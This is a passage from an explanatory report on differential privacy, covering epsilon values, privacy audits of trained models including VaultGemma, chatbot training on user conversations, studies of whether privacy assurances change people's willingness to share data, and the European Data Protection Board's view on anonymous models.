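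The Sandbox did little to reduce data collection compared with ordinary tracking, because Topics ran alongside third-party cookies for nearly everyone. The exception was a test that began in January 2024, when Chrome switched off those cookies for about 1% of its users. Advertisers could use both Topics and cookies for anyone who had both switched on. The extra data collected was probably of little use to them, since the CMA expected the tools to add little where cookies remained available. Grib and colleagues also found code calling some of the restricted tools after their crawler had refused consent. Earlier research attributed such calls mostly to faulty consent software.

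Google is still working on ways to measure whether advertisements lead to sales. Its engineers are developing a browser standard for this with Mozilla and Meta through the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards.

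## The privacy parameters actually used, from phones to large language models

Gboard's first model with a formal privacy guarantee had an epsilon of 8.9, Apple's emoji counts use 4, and Google reports 1 for its analysis of Recorder transcripts. These values can't be compared directly, because each covers a different amount of data over a different period. Even a single epsilon means little without an estimate of what an attacker could learn.

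### Epsilon as a risk

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Ana's phone helped to train a model, and at first puts the chance at 50%. The attacker then studies the finished model. Differential privacy makes any given result at most e^ε times as likely with Ana's data as without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into a limit on the attacker's odds:

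odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds beforehand.

An attacker who starts out 50% certain has odds of 1 to 1, so that certainty can rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The limit is lower for an attacker who starts out less certain.

| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8.9 | 99.99% | 98.7% |

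These figures ignore delta, which is roughly the probability that the limit fails. For Gboard it is one in ten billion.

An epsilon of 8.9 therefore seems to promise almost nothing, but it limits only the worst case, meaning the most unusual person and the most revealing result the system could produce. Systems differ in how often they come near that limit. The coin-flip survey reaches it every time. Its epsilon is ln 3, which allows a rise from 50% to 75%, and anyone who starts out 50% sure that a person's true answer is yes becomes exactly 75% sure after hearing a "yes".

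Gboard's noise follows a bell curve, so the limit is far from the typical case. The first Spanish model had a rho of 0.81, which means the results with Ana's data and the results without it form two curves whose centres are at most √(2 × 0.81), or 1.27, standard deviations apart. An attacker who knows everything except whether Ana took part can guess which curve the model came from correctly at most 74% of the time. A result that would make the attacker 99.9% sure turns up in fewer than one training run in a million.

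Developers accept large epsilons because small ones make models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a model sorts small pictures into ten classes. Models trained without privacy protection classify more than 99% correctly. The best private result the paper cites at an epsilon of about 1 was 60%, and getting above 80% took an epsilon of about 8.

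### What audits of trained models find

A proof gives an upper bound on epsilon, while an audit gives a lower bound by attacking the system. The auditor creates an artificial record, called a canary, and trains the model many times, including the canary in only some of the runs. The auditor then uses an attack to guess which models were trained on it. If the attack reports the canary in 60% of the runs that included it and 1% of those that didn't, a report is 60 times as likely with the canary as without, so the true epsilon is at least ln 60, or about 4.1, ignoring delta and sampling error.

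Developers hoped such tests would show that large epsilons overstate the real privacy loss, but for DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the most common private training method, they mostly haven't. Modi and colleagues report that audits often find a lower bound on epsilon within about 30% of the proven upper bound. The first audits to come this close assumed an unrealistically strong attacker, who could choose exactly how the canary pushed the model's parameters. Later audits came nearly as close with only a planted picture and access to the final model. Privacy loss can therefore approach the worst case for a record chosen to stand out. Most people's records stand out less, and an audit using them would find less leakage.

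A low floor is harder to interpret, because the attack may have been weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes canaries optimized to be easy to detect. With them, the same kind of image model yielded floors several times higher than in earlier work, though at an epsilon of 1 the noise hid most of the signal. Modi and colleagues then added a filter that drops outlying examples during training, which left the proven epsilon unchanged but cut the audited one to about zero. They write that either the filtered models really are more private or auditors need better tests.

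Auditing a language model requires a different kind of canary. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Google model on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They had the model write odd but readable emails as canaries, added 3,000 to the training data and held back another 3,000 for comparison. One attack checked whether training had made a canary more probable. Another gave the model a canary's first 50 tokens and prompted it for the next ten.

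The researchers also audited synthetic data. They had the fine-tuned model write new emails, trained a second model on those emails, and looked for the original canaries in the second model. An attacker who saw only the synthetic emails could often tell which canaries had been in the first model's training data, and could sometimes reconstruct their text. Most of these tests used models trained without differential privacy, so they measure the risk but provide little evidence of how well noise removes it.

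*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) covers private training for two smaller language models. In the eight settings where the theoretical limit was low enough for a breach to show up, measured memorisation never exceeded it. Without noise, the measure rose from 0.007 for text that appeared once in the training data to 0.552 for text that appeared eight times. According to the study, trying to make a model recite its training data is an unreliable test, because a model may fail to recite a passage even when a membership test detects its presence in the data almost perfectly.

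### Why two equal epsilons can differ

The unit of privacy makes the largest difference. Google once shared data on people's movements with researchers at a seemingly strong epsilon of 0.66, but that figure covered only one person's trips between two particular areas, each of about 1.3 square kilometres, in one week. Someone who travelled between ten pairs of places had an epsilon of up to 6.6 for that week. The paper about the work didn't state the unit, so readers could assume that 0.66 covered everything about a person. Google's researchers published a clarification after others pointed this out, according to Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

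The word "user" can mean a device, an account or a household. Someone with a phone and a tablet may count as two users, each with its own privacy budget.

The period an epsilon covers matters as much. Desfontaines compares a system with an epsilon of 0.2 per person per day to one with an epsilon of 3 per person per month. The daily system protects what someone did on a single day much better, but its epsilon adds up to 6 over 30 days, so the monthly system protects the whole month better. Apple's emoji reports have an epsilon of 4 per day, which adds up to 1,460 over a year for anyone who could link the reports.

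Adding up the epsilons overstates the total privacy loss when a system makes many small releases, because the evidence from different days partly cancels out. A daily epsilon of 0.1 adds up to 36.5 over a year, but accounting in rho gives about 11, at a delta of 10⁻⁵. This accounting doesn't help when the daily epsilon is 4.

An epsilon also depends on where the noise is added and what an observer can see. In Google's old method for finding new words, each phone's report had a local epsilon of 10. Desfontaines lists a central epsilon of 0.32 for the same reports, which applies to someone who sees only the combined results. Both numbers are correct, but relying on the smaller one means trusting that nobody looked at the individual reports.

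Epsilon depends on delta too. Xu and Zhang report epsilons of 0.994 to 13.69 for Gboard's models at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, while Desfontaines gives 0.69 to 10.61 because he converts every system that reports rho to a delta of 10⁻⁵. It also depends on what the guarantee compares. Most systems compare the data with and without a person, while the US census compares one person's answers with any other answers that person could have given. Replacing a person amounts to removing one and adding another, so an epsilon of 1 under the usual definition can become 2 under the census's.

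### Published values

The Gboard and VaultGemma rows below come from Google's own accounts, and the others come from Desfontaines. A delta of 0 means the deployment reports only epsilon.

| Deployment | Epsilon | Delta | What it covers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gboard language models | 0.994–13.69 | 10⁻¹⁰ | One device, one training run | Central |
| Google, VaultGemma | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One passage of 1,024 tokens, all of training | Central |
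| Google, Covid-19 mobility reports | 2.64 | 0 | One user, one day | Central |
| Apple, popular emoji | 4 | 0 | One user, one day | Local |
| Apple, new words | 16 | 0 | One user, one day | Local |
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | 1.672 | 0 | One user, six hours | Local |
| Microsoft, suggested replies in Office | 4 | under 10⁻⁷ | Probably one user, six months | Central |
| LinkedIn, audience figures for marketers | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | One user, one month, one analyst | Central |
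| Meta, dataset of links shared on Facebook | 1.69 | 10⁻⁵ | All recorded actions, for 96.6% of users | Central |
| Meta, Covid-19 movement maps | 2 | 0 | One user, one day | Central |
| US Census Bureau, 2020 redistricting data | about 13.6 | 10⁻⁵ | One person, one release | Central |

Only three of these rows concern training a model, and the rest concern statistics. Microsoft's Windows figure, which looks like one of the strongest in the table, covers only six hours, and a computer that reported in every six-hour period would use an epsilon of 6.7 a day. LinkedIn's figure of 34.9, which looks like the weakest, is the most that an analyst can accumulate in a month by using up the query limit, and each query has an epsilon of only 0.15. LinkedIn also gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a query on the same day, so an analyst can't average the noise away. Analysts who pooled their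 answers could still exceed 34.9.

The census figure is converted from rho, the measure of privacy loss the bureau uses. The bureau set rho at 2.63 for the redistricting data, which the usual formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), converts to an epsilon of 13.6. Finer methods give slightly less. The bureau published five more sets of tables from the same census, with rho values from 2.5 to 19.8. All six together have a rho of about 55, or an epsilon of roughly 106. That is a very loose guarantee on paper, but the census is also the simplest case to judge against a baseline. The bureau has to collect everyone's answers whether or not it adds noise, so the noise could only reduce exposure.

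The pandemic maps and Meta's link dataset differ because they gave outsiders figures that the companies might otherwise have kept private. Most of the companies would have held the underlying records anyway.

Some organisations publish less. Google has said only that the epsilon for a model that helps Android users select text is "in the hundreds", which is too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Apple gave an epsilon of 1 for learning which scenes people photograph, but didn't state the privacy unit. Microsoft's account of its suggested replies also omitted the unit, and the six-month figure in the table comes from a separate post about the company's general policy. Desfontaines warns against using his list to judge whole organisations, since the parameters don't show how a company collected the data, how long it keeps them or who can see them.

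### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Training this way from scratch matters because many developers add noise only when they fine-tune an existing model on sensitive data. By then the model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and adding noise later doesn't erase them.

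Google trained the model with DP-SGD on 13 trillion tokens, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each step sampled about 518,000 sequences at random and computed how each would change the model. It then capped each change at a fixed size, added the changes up and mixed in noise. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

These settings, listed in the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), show how little noise is needed when the pool of data is large enough. The noise was only 0.61 times the clipping limit, compared with seven times for Gboard, and it was spread over 80 times as many contributions. Random selection, which Gboard's engineers had to do without, largely made this possible. The data held about 12.7 billion sequences, so each had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given step and took part about four times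 in all. An attacker can't tell which steps to examine.

The privacy protection still made Google's model much less capable. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, with an ordinary Google model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, harder questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
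| School science, easier questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that privately trained models now match ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since VaultGemma trails GPT-2 on three of the six tests and scores close to chance on the harder science questions. Part of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from using the older Gemma 2 design and data, not from privacy. The steep loss on trivia is expected, because an obscure fact may appear in only a few sequences, and the noise hides anything that depends on so few.

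The guarantee covers one sequence, roughly 750 words. Google's engineers explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can repeat one that occurs in many. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mix could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a passage that appeared seven times, the simple rule for groups gives an epsilon of 14 and raises the delta from about one in nine billion to about one in 8,000. Someone whose name and address appear on hundreds of pages gets no meaningful protection. Sinha and McKenna agree that a guarantee for each user would be better wherever a developer can tell whose data is whose, which is rarely possible with web pages.

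Google tested for memorisation by giving each model 50 tokens from a training document to continue. Over about a million samples, VaultGemma never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model did so at a detectable rate. This is good evidence that VaultGemma does not recite its training data, but *Memorization Is Not Extraction* found that this kind of test can miss what a membership test detects.

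VaultGemma reduced what someone can extract from the finished model, but it trained on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, so it did not reduce data collection. Google's model page, *vaultgemma-1b*, suggests fine-tuning it on sensitive data in fields such as health care and finance, which could help to open up records that organisations now hold back.

Google doesn't seem to have followed VaultGemma with a larger model. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, a list of the company's posts on the subject, shows no successor up to early October 2026. In June, one of VaultGemma's lead engineers gave a conference talk about using the same software to fine-tune models on companies' own data (Sinha, 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*), which is a much smaller job than training a whole model privately.

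### Training on people's conversations with chatbots

Chatbot companies already hold people's conversations. Under the terms in force in late 2025, the leading companies also trained on many of them.

OpenAI used chats from personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless people switched off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". It excluded temporary chats and, by default, business customers. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months unless people changed the setting. It kept human-reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the person deleted their history. Anthropic had long told consumers that it wouldn't train on their chats unless they sent feedback or its safety systems flagged something. In August 2025 it asked them to choose whether to allow training, on a screen where the switch was already on. It extended storage from 30 days to five years for people who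 agreed.

The companies described steps to remove or obscure personal details before training. These filters catch phone numbers and email addresses more easily than a story only one person could have told, and they don't limit what a model can retain. None of the three companies stated an epsilon for this training. Desfontaines's list has no entry for a chatbot trained on its users' conversations, and the closest is Microsoft's system for suggesting replies. Google's epsilon of 1 for Recorder covers counting, not training.

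If this is the largest recent expansion in the use of personal text, it counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. The companies did it with default settings and a consent screen. They already had access to the chats, so privacy-enhancing techniques such as cryptography would have gained them little.

The comparison also supports the critics in one respect. Google and Apple used privacy techniques on data that they couldn't easily have uploaded. Companies have mostly collected data in the ordinary way when no serious obstacle prevented it. A company's use of an expensive privacy technique may therefore be a sign that it could not have had the data otherwise. If so, the technique should be compared with not using the data at all. The census is an exception, and a legal duty of confidentiality or plain caution could lead to others.

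For chatbots the baseline is ordinary training, so differential privacy would be a reduction. The guarantee would have to cover each person, because under VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 per sequence, someone whose chats filled 500 sequences would have an epsilon of 1,000. A company could instead limit what each user contributes, as Gboard does, and add noise only while fine-tuning on chats, after ordinary training on other text. Microsoft's policy of an epsilon of 4 per user over six months suggests that this is feasible for some products. But the company's model would lose quality while its competitors' models did not, and no rule requires the change. The company might also use the guarantee to argue that people no longer need an opt-out, though there is no sign of that yet.

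### A public register and the US guidelines

In a 2019 paper subtitled "Expose your Epsilons!", Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed that organisations publish their parameters in a shared "Epsilon Registry". They had interviewed practitioners and wanted them to be able to learn from one another's choices. Without such a register, engineers looked up values in blog posts and shared spreadsheets. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, observe that these few examples, notably Desfontaines's list, were becoming the benchmarks for new systems. That is a weak basis for a standard, since a company can justify an epsilon of 8 by citing another company that uses the same value.

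Experts offer little firmer guidance on choosing epsilon. Desfontaines writes elsewhere about large epsilons: "Ask 10 differential privacy experts, and you'll likely get 10 different answers." Dwork told Harvard SEAS, in *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, that the choice is a policy question, not a technical one, even though general audiences always ask her first how to make it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) as a draft in December 2023, partly to meet a presidential order on AI, and in final form in March 2025. The guidelines should help a buyer check, for example, a software vendor's promise that nobody could re-identify a person in its data. They use a pyramid to arrange the factors that determine a guarantee's strength, and they list common mistakes.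 They don't set a value for the privacy parameter. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

An early form of the register now exists. The Irish company Oblivious began a prototype in 2024, and the Harvard-led project OpenDP developed it further. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) reports a study in which the researchers filled a test version with 21 deployments and had 16 practitioners try it. Many of the practitioners thought it could become a hub for the field. By December 2025 the live version had more than 30 entries, each with a card that gives epsilon along with the unit, the noise and other choices.

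NIST has proposed to host the register, and took public comments on the plan until 5 December 2025. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), a February slide deck, gave a target launch date of around August 2026. In March the group was still revising its proposal, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*, and Harvard's announcement of the register described NIST's decision as pending.

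Under the plan, an editorial board will check whether entries are complete but won't judge the deployments. OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* likewise sorts entries into tiers by how much detail they disclose, so a company could reach the top tier with a very weak guarantee. The proposal's supporters expect openness to push parameters down, because lawyers, policymakers and competitors could compare them. That pressure can only work on organisations that use differential privacy, since a company that trains on conversations without it has no epsilon to disclose.

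## Do people share more when told their data are protected?

A public register of epsilons would help engineers and lawyers, but people deciding whether to share data usually see only a sentence or two about how it is protected. Yew and colleagues warned that such assurances could persuade people to share more than they would if they understood what the assurances meant. In online experiments, general assurances have mostly done little to change how much people share, while specific statements about who can see the data or how likely a leak is have had a larger effect.

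### A test of privacy theatre

Critics call a protection "privacy theatre" when it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, tested whether vague descriptions of differential privacy have this effect. They asked Americans for a year of browsing history, reduced to a table of which of 200 websites each person had visited. A script would randomly flip some of the entries before the table left the browser.

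Each answer had a 1%, 25% or 49% chance of being flipped. At 1%, nearly every answer in the table would be true, and epsilon was 920. Even at 49%, where each answer is close to a coin toss, epsilon was 9, because the small privacy losses from 200 answers add up.

Each participant read one of three descriptions. The first came from Uber and left out the strength of the protection. The second, adapted from Apple, gave the epsilon without explaining it. The researchers wrote the third, which included roughly how many of a participant's 200 answers would change. If privacy theatre worked, people offered the 1% version would share more after reading Uber's text than after reading the researchers' text.

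The main experiment had 308 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. The researchers asked participants whether they would share their history before showing them the description, then asked them to actually upload it. People who agreed saw a progress bar, but the researchers collected nothing and said so at the end.

Neither the description nor the strength of the protection had a significant effect on how many people agreed to share their data. About 76% gave the same answer both times, and of the 73 people who changed their minds, more switched to refusing than to agreeing. Many of those who shared wrote that they had nothing to hide, wanted to help or trusted the researchers.

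This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 36% had refused at first. An assurance could therefore have won over only about 110 people, spread over nine groups. The one hint of an effect was in the group that read the plain description of the weakest protection, where none of the nine people who had refused at first later agreed. A larger follow-up study did not support the researchers' predictions either. All of the participants were dealing with a university team, and they might have treated a company differently.

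Many participants misunderstood the protection. In both this experiment and an earlier one with 365 people, 59% understood that a thief who stole the data could not be sure which sites a person had visited. Only 29% in the first experiment and 39% in the second realised that the researchers could not be sure either.

### Which leaks people care about

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) surveyed 2,424 American crowdworkers about two imaginary requests, one for their salary and one for their medical records. In the first survey, 1,216 people picked the kinds of leak they wanted to know more about. The researchers then told them the risk of each, which was randomly set to zero, to about the chance of someone breaking into their bank account that year, or to something higher.

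The table gives odds ratios comparing people told there was no risk with people told the risk was high, counting only those who cared about that leak. Odds are the number of people who agree for each one who refuses, so an odds ratio of 2 would raise agreement from 50% to 67%, and a ratio of 3 would raise it to 75%.

| Who might learn the information | People who cared | Odds ratio for sharing, no risk against high risk |
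|---|---|---|
| Other organisations that receive the data | 60.3% | 1.97 |
| The organisation collecting it | 55.3% | 1.61 |
| Hackers | 52.1% | 2.97 |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | 1.23 (not significant) |
| Readers of published charts | 40.8% | 1.48 (not significant) |
| Police with a court order | 39.8% | 2.07 |

Local differential privacy protects against all six leaks. Central differential privacy alone protects only against leaks through charts, and assuring people about those leaks had no clear effect on data sharing.

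For their second survey, of 1,208 people, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 published descriptions of differential privacy, most of which did not distinguish the local version from the central one. They wrote six typical examples and showed each participant one or none. Every description made people expect more protection from at least one kind of leak. One with the promise of "almost no risk by joining the dataset" multiplied by 2.6 the odds that participants believed hackers could not learn their information. That belief is wrong for a system that uses the central version.

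Yet none of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share. The odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 1.48, so the best of them may still have a moderate effect. Cummings and colleagues think the descriptions often reassured people about leaks that didn't worry them. On this evidence, standard descriptions mislead people about how their data are protected, but this seldom changes whether they share.

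### Noise before or after collection

Explanations had a more positive effect on sharing in an earlier study, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Participants imagined installing a health app and chose, for each of 14 questions, whether the company's server could use their answer. Half of the questions covered sensitive matters such as drug use or medication. In the first experiment, with 465 people, descriptions of differential privacy increased sharing for the sensitive questions, but not overall, compared with a group that read only about the benefits.

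Two features of the analysis weaken that result. The researchers dropped people who failed a question about the description, but they asked it only of people who had read one, so the protected groups kept their more attentive members. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's 14 answers as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

The comparison between the two versions of differential privacy is more useful, because both groups had to pass the check. When the descriptions gave only definitions, people let the server use 49.7% of their answers under the local version and 54.0% under the central one, although the local version protects them better. In a later experiment with 468 people, the descriptions stated whether the protection depended on trusting the company, and the order reversed, with 58.7% under the local version and 52.6%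 under the central one.

Other studies found the same preference for the local version. In *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022), average willingness to share was 5.06 for the local version and 4.44 for the central one. Purpose mattered nearly as much, with 5.05 for research on disease control and 4.60 for commercial use. In *Models Matter* (2024), Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues surveyed 698 people about giving medical records to a non-profit. The odds of sharing were 1.46 times as high under the local version as under the central one. The form of the explanation did not affect willingness to share.

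Before that survey, Smart and colleagues tested their explanations in interviews. A diagram of the central version showed hackers on the same side of the "privacy barrier" as the stored data, yet two of the four people who saw it said the barrier would keep hackers out. A privacy label listing who could and could not see the data worked better.

### Telling people the odds

In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) told people what a particular epsilon would mean for them. The 963 participants imagined that a workplace survey asked whether their manager supported them, and that they wanted to answer "no" but feared retaliation.

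The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the manager knows that everyone else answered "yes". The true number of noes is therefore 1 if the employee answers and 0 if the employee stays out. The company adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to this number before reporting it, and the manager suspects the employee if the reported number is above one half. The probability of suspicion is 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) if the employee answered and ½e^(−ε/2) otherwise.

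| Epsilon | Reports out of 100 that would make the manager suspect an employee who answered | The same for an employee who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 39 |
| 2 | 82 | 18 |
| 4 | 93 | 7 |

Some participants read these odds in words, and others also saw them as rows of icons. A third group saw examples of the noisy numbers the manager might receive. Of the two comparison groups, one read a description that left out epsilon, and the other read a scenario with no protection.

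Information about epsilon made people more willing to share. Compared with the description that left it out, the odds of sharing were more than twice as high when people were told the odds in words, and nearly four times as high when they saw sample reports. People were also less willing to share when the protection was weaker. Each extra unit of epsilon, which means weaker protection, cut the odds of sharing by about 19%, so going from 0.5 to 4 roughly halved them.

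This is the best evidence that people can respond sensibly to a privacy guarantee. But the people shown sample reports, who shared the most, also understood the risk least, even less than the group given no protection. A company that chose its explanation to maximize data collection would have picked the sample reports.

### Enclaves and AI

Secure enclaves are harder to explain. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, surveyed 966 Americans in 2024 about imaginary medical studies and smart-home devices, some of which involved AI. In the first of two surveys, 469 people each read one of 12 explanations. Plain language and a named threat, such as malicious software on the same computer, improved understanding.

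The explanations had almost no effect on people's willingness to take part or buy the device. Across the four scenarios, 20% to 22.4% said they definitely would, and another 50.4% to 55.7% said they might. People correctly answered 86.5% of questions about what enclaves can do and 71.5% of questions about what they can't. But the researchers told everyone in the first survey that an enclave protected the data, so the survey measured the effect of explaining an enclave, not the effect of having one.

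McCall and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier smart-home study by Musale and colleagues, in which people who understood enclaves were more comfortable with data collection. The two findings are compatible, because people who understand enclaves may already be more at ease with technology, in which case teaching others about enclaves wouldn't make them more comfortable.

Work on AI also suggests that general attitudes matter more than design details. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in 240 people's willingness to share data with transparent and opaque AI systems. People who trusted AI in general were more willing to share. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly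 sensitive, above the contents of emails. They objected to companies passing the conversations on, particularly without consent and anonymisation. Neither study tested a privacy technique used in AI training.

### The feeling of control

Older research looks at control. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein asked students sensitive questions and varied how much control they had over the publication of their answers. Students with more control disclosed more, even when the change let more people see their answers. The researchers concluded that a tool meant to protect people can leave them more exposed if it makes them less careful.

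This finding doesn't carry over directly to differential privacy or enclaves, which run in the background and give people nothing to decide. It applies better to the settings around them, such as a switch for sharing analytics or Apple's opt-in screen for Siri recordings. A person who chooses "Share Audio and Text" controls whether Apple gets the recordings, but not which models the recordings train or what the assistant's replies contain.

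### From survey answers to real choices

Most of these experiments measure what people say they would do. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro cite earlier research showing that people disclose more sensitive information than they predict, and that perceived risk predicts their intentions better than their actions. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how much a privacy assurance matters. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein had students answer sensitive questions, but varied the students' control over publication rather than a privacy technique. Of the experiments described here on privacy techniques, only Smart, Sood and Vaccaro's made people think they were handing over data, through a staged upload, and it found no effect.

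*Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 people in six countries used a working recommendation system for 53 days. Their devices trained it by federated learning with differential privacy, and their viewing records stayed on the devices. The trial was too small to settle whether people share more when told their data are protected, and since everyone had this protection, it can't show how many would have joined without it.

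None of the studies described here compares how many people opted in to a real product before and after its maker announced a protection. That comparison would test the critics' claim much better than another survey, and Apple and Google could make it from their own records if they tracked how many users had each setting on. But it would be of little use for a product like Gboard, which learns from people unless they switch the setting off. An assurance could affect sharing in such a product only by keeping people from opting out, which a survey about agreeing to share does not measure.

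### When sharing more is the right choice

Economists expect protection to increase sharing. *Differential Privacy* (2014) proposes a method for choosing epsilon in which a payment or other benefit has to cover the expected cost of taking part in a study. Suppose someone already has a 1% risk that an insurer will learn of an illness and charge $10,000 more, an expected cost of $100. Joining a study with an epsilon of 0.1 can multiply that risk by at most e^0.1, adding up to about $10.50 to the expected cost. An epsilon of 1 could add $172, and an epsilon of 4 could add $5,360. With a small epsilon, a modest benefit is enough to make joining worthwhile.

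Protection doesn't always bring in more data, though. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) models data holders who could pool their data. Stronger privacy protection means they give up less privacy by joining, but the added noise makes the pooled results less accurate, so they also gain less from joining.

Dwork's original case for differential privacy rests on the same reasoning. If the guarantee holds, someone who refuses because of a risk the method has removed is making a mistake, and everyone who would have used the results loses a little. Some people who refused Smart, Sood and Vaccaro's request may have made this mistake, since most participants wrongly thought the researchers would see their true browsing history.

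Xiong and colleagues went further and counted increased sharing as a benefit of explaining the technique. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro objected that a good explanation should reduce sharing when the protection is poor. Their test is better because it measures whether people's choices follow the strength of the guarantee. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' survey, people's choices did follow it, at least when they learned the odds.

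Even a well-informed choice accounts only for the risk from a person's own record. Dwork's insurance applicant and her colleagues each lose almost nothing by joining the database, but if enough of them join, the insurer can raise premiums for everyone in their line of work.

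## What regulators have decided about privacy techniques

People who agree to share their data can weigh only the risk to themselves, so limits on what a developer does with the results have to come mostly from the law. Developers who use privacy techniques would like the law to reward them, and the greatest reward would be exemption. If a phone's update, an encrypted upload or a finished model didn't count as personal data, the GDPR's rules on purpose, objection and deletion would not apply to it. A smaller reward would be for the technique to count in the developer's favour when a regulator decides whether the training is lawful. European regulators have readily counted these techniques in developers' favour, but they have set strict conditions for exemption.

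### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's national authorities agree on common positions, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB responded in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The board rules out anonymity for models designed to give out personal data about people in the training set, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. Other models have to be assessed case by case, because personal data can stay "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody intended it. To claim anonymity, a developer has to show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model itself is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of someone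 obtaining such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

This has to hold for every person in the training data, so a good average is not enough. The score that Borsukiewicz and colleagues devised for synthetic faces, for example, barely changes when a generator copies ten real people. Differential privacy suits the requirement better because it limits the worst case, and the board tells regulators to check for it or a similar method. But the board doesn't name an acceptable epsilon. A developer could argue that an epsilon of 1 per person leaves an insignificant risk. At 8.9, the epsilon of Gboard's first Spanish model, the developer would have to rely on evidence that real attacks are much less successful than the guarantee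 allows.

The board lists other evidence that regulators can ask for:

- how the developer chose its data sources and removed irrelevant personal data
- reviews of the code and audits of the design
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make the model recite its training data
- the amount of training data compared with the number of parameters

The last item resembles the size calculation for Foresight. None of this evidence is conclusive. The board notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. A filter on a chatbot's replies makes it harder to get personal data by asking questions, but it doesn't protect against someone who has a copy of the model. A developer that can't support its claim of anonymity may breach the GDPR for that reason alone, because the law requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

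The conclusion can also depend on who has access. The board expects regulators to require different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can download. VaultGemma, which Google released openly, would therefore face stricter testing than a similar model kept inside a company.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the board says the earlier breach should not affect the model's use, provided the developer can show that running it involves no personal data. In that case, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, though regulators could still act against the unlawful training. The FTC was harsher with Everalbum, ordering it to delete models built on wrongly acquired photographs. Under the board's reasoning, a company in a similar position might keep its model if it had trained with strong enough differential privacy, although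 the GDPR would still cover each new face the model processed. The board's approach encourages developers to protect the people in their training data, but it also lets them keep the benefit of data they had no right to use.

### How safeguards count when a model is not anonymous

A developer whose model isn't anonymous needs a legal basis for using personal data. Companies that don't ask for consent often rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, a developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. The board accepts that building a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud can be a legitimate interest.

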